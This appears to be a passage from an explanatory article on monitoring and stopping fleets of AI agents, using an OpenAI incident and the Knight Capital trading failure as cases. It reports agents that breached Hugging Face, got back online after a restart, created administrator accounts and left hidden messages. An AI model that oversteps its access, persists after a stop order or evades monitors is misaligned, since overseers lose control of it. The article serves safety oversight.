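OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were back on the internet early on 8 July and the breach began on 11 July, so a monitor would have had about three days of suspicious activity to flag. With a day's notice, even a stop as slow as the one in September would have come before the breach.

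But OpenAI made this assessment itself, after the event. For its investigation, it had improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the assessment may overstate how well the system would catch other kinds of misbehaviour. A fairer test would use a kind that nobody had tuned the monitors to find.

A page also doesn't guarantee a stop. Staff received an alert on 27 June, investigated it competently and let the test run.

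The 20% figure given earlier is the extra computing as a share of what the monitored models use while running, though OpenAI says it varies a lot. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 agents takes as much computing as running 200 more. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing the system covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it covers half, the overall increase is 10%.

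### Ten million dollars a minute

In some systems, half an hour is far too long to take over a decision. On 1 August 2012, a fault in automated trading software cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order. At that rate, about $10 million a minute, spending the full 30 minutes checking whether the alarm was false would have cost about $300 million.

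A technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last one, where an old, disused program started running again. Before trading opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Nobody had designed these emails as alarms, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. After trading opened, the system sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 from customers.

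The first attempt at a repair spread the fault from one server to eight. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old program on those servers too. The Commission found that Knight had no adequate procedures to guide its staff in an incident, and staff were trying to diagnose the problem while the system kept trading.

No AI agent was involved in Knight's losses, but agents that make payments or switch power could also do harm faster than people can discuss it. Operators of such systems need an automatic limit that acts before anyone understands the cause. At Knight's average rate of loss, a cut-off at $20 million in losses would have stopped trading after about two minutes.

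### What a stop has to do

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that telling an agent to stop does little if it can keep using its tools. A reliable stop therefore disables the agent's logins and its harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), regardless of what the model replies.

One stop command has to reach every agent, including any helpers the agents have started. If the command works on each agent 99.5% of the time, about five agents in a fleet of 1,000 will keep running, and the chance of stopping all 1,000 is under 1%. Sending the command directly to everything on the operator's register is safer than relying on agents to pass it to their helpers. The operator can then look for activity from anything that isn't on the register.

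The operator also has to revoke the agents' access, including any access they acquired while running. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 places where agents had left messages. Revoking only the logins the company had issued would have left those accounts in place.

Stan cites experts who doubt that a kill switch for advanced AI would work, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. An operator of a critical system has an easier job. The mobile operator, for example, only has to stop its supplier's model from changing anything on the operator's network, even if the model keeps running elsewhere.

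Each task needs its own safe state. An agent drafting a report can stop mid-sentence. One that has switched off a mast to repair it should finish the repair or restore the old setting before stopping. Ordinary software should be able to do this if the agent itself is the problem. Engineers have to choose the safe state for each task in advance, because a night supervisor can't work it out for 1,000 unfinished jobs.

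Once the fleet is stopped, people have to take over the work that can't wait. Suppose the fleet makes 100 repairs an hour, and an engineer needs 30 minutes to do one by hand. Replacing all the agents would take 50 engineers working at once. If only one repair in ten affects emergency calls, five engineers could keep up with those, with no time to spare. They would need their own logins, an up-to-date record of the agents' changes, and recent practice, which they may not have if their company relies heavily on automation.

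### The stand-down drill

A rehearsal can reveal faults like the failed stop of 20 September. Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access any systems. It recommends running the drill on agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

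The mobile operator might run a drill one night without warning the engineer on duty. A manager announces that a fault is spreading, the engineer gives the stop command, and observers time how long the last agent takes to stop. The observers try the agents' old logins, look for helpers that are still running and check whether each mast is in its safe state. The engineers then handle urgent repairs for an hour. The operator should start on a simulated network and then move to one quiet district, because the drill itself could cause a loss of service.

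The article argues that an organisation should give agents no access to its systems until it is sure they will obey an order to stop. No number of drills can make it certain. Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the stop could still fail up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. But one failed drill is enough to show that something needs fixing. Operators should repeat the drill after changing the model, the harness or the staff rota. According to Stan, California's governor signed an order on 18 September directing officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

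### When stopping does harm

OpenAI can pause a test at the cost of time and money. Stopping the agents that keep a phone network running could prevent someone from calling an ambulance, so an operator can't treat a pause as automatically safe. A simple rule compares the two risks. Stop the agents if

chance that the alarm is real × harm that stopping would prevent > harm that stopping would cause

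Suppose a spreading fault would cause 200 hours of lost service, and stopping the agents would cause 10 hours because some repairs would go undone. The operator should stop them if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10 / 200, or 5%. If engineers can take over the urgent repairs and reduce the loss from stopping to 2 hours, the threshold falls to 1%. An operator that can still run the service by hand can therefore act on weaker evidence, before the fault has spread as far.

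These numbers are guesses, and nobody will have time to argue about them in an emergency. Managers can settle the thresholds beforehand and authorize the person on duty to act on them without calling a director.

A partial stop often does less harm than stopping every agent. The operator could let agents keep reading alarms and suggesting repairs but require an engineer's approval for changes, or stop only the agents in one district. This works well when the cause is known, such as a faulty update that only some of the agents have received. It's riskier when agents are influencing one another, because those left running may still have the messages that started the failure.

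Operators also need a rule for restarting, since OpenAI's agents were back on the internet about a day after its July restart. In September, the company said it would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further with simulated attacks. A hospital or power company might be under pressure to restart within hours. It could bring back ten agents first, under prior approval, and keep the engineers on duty until those ten had handled the conditions that caused the failure.
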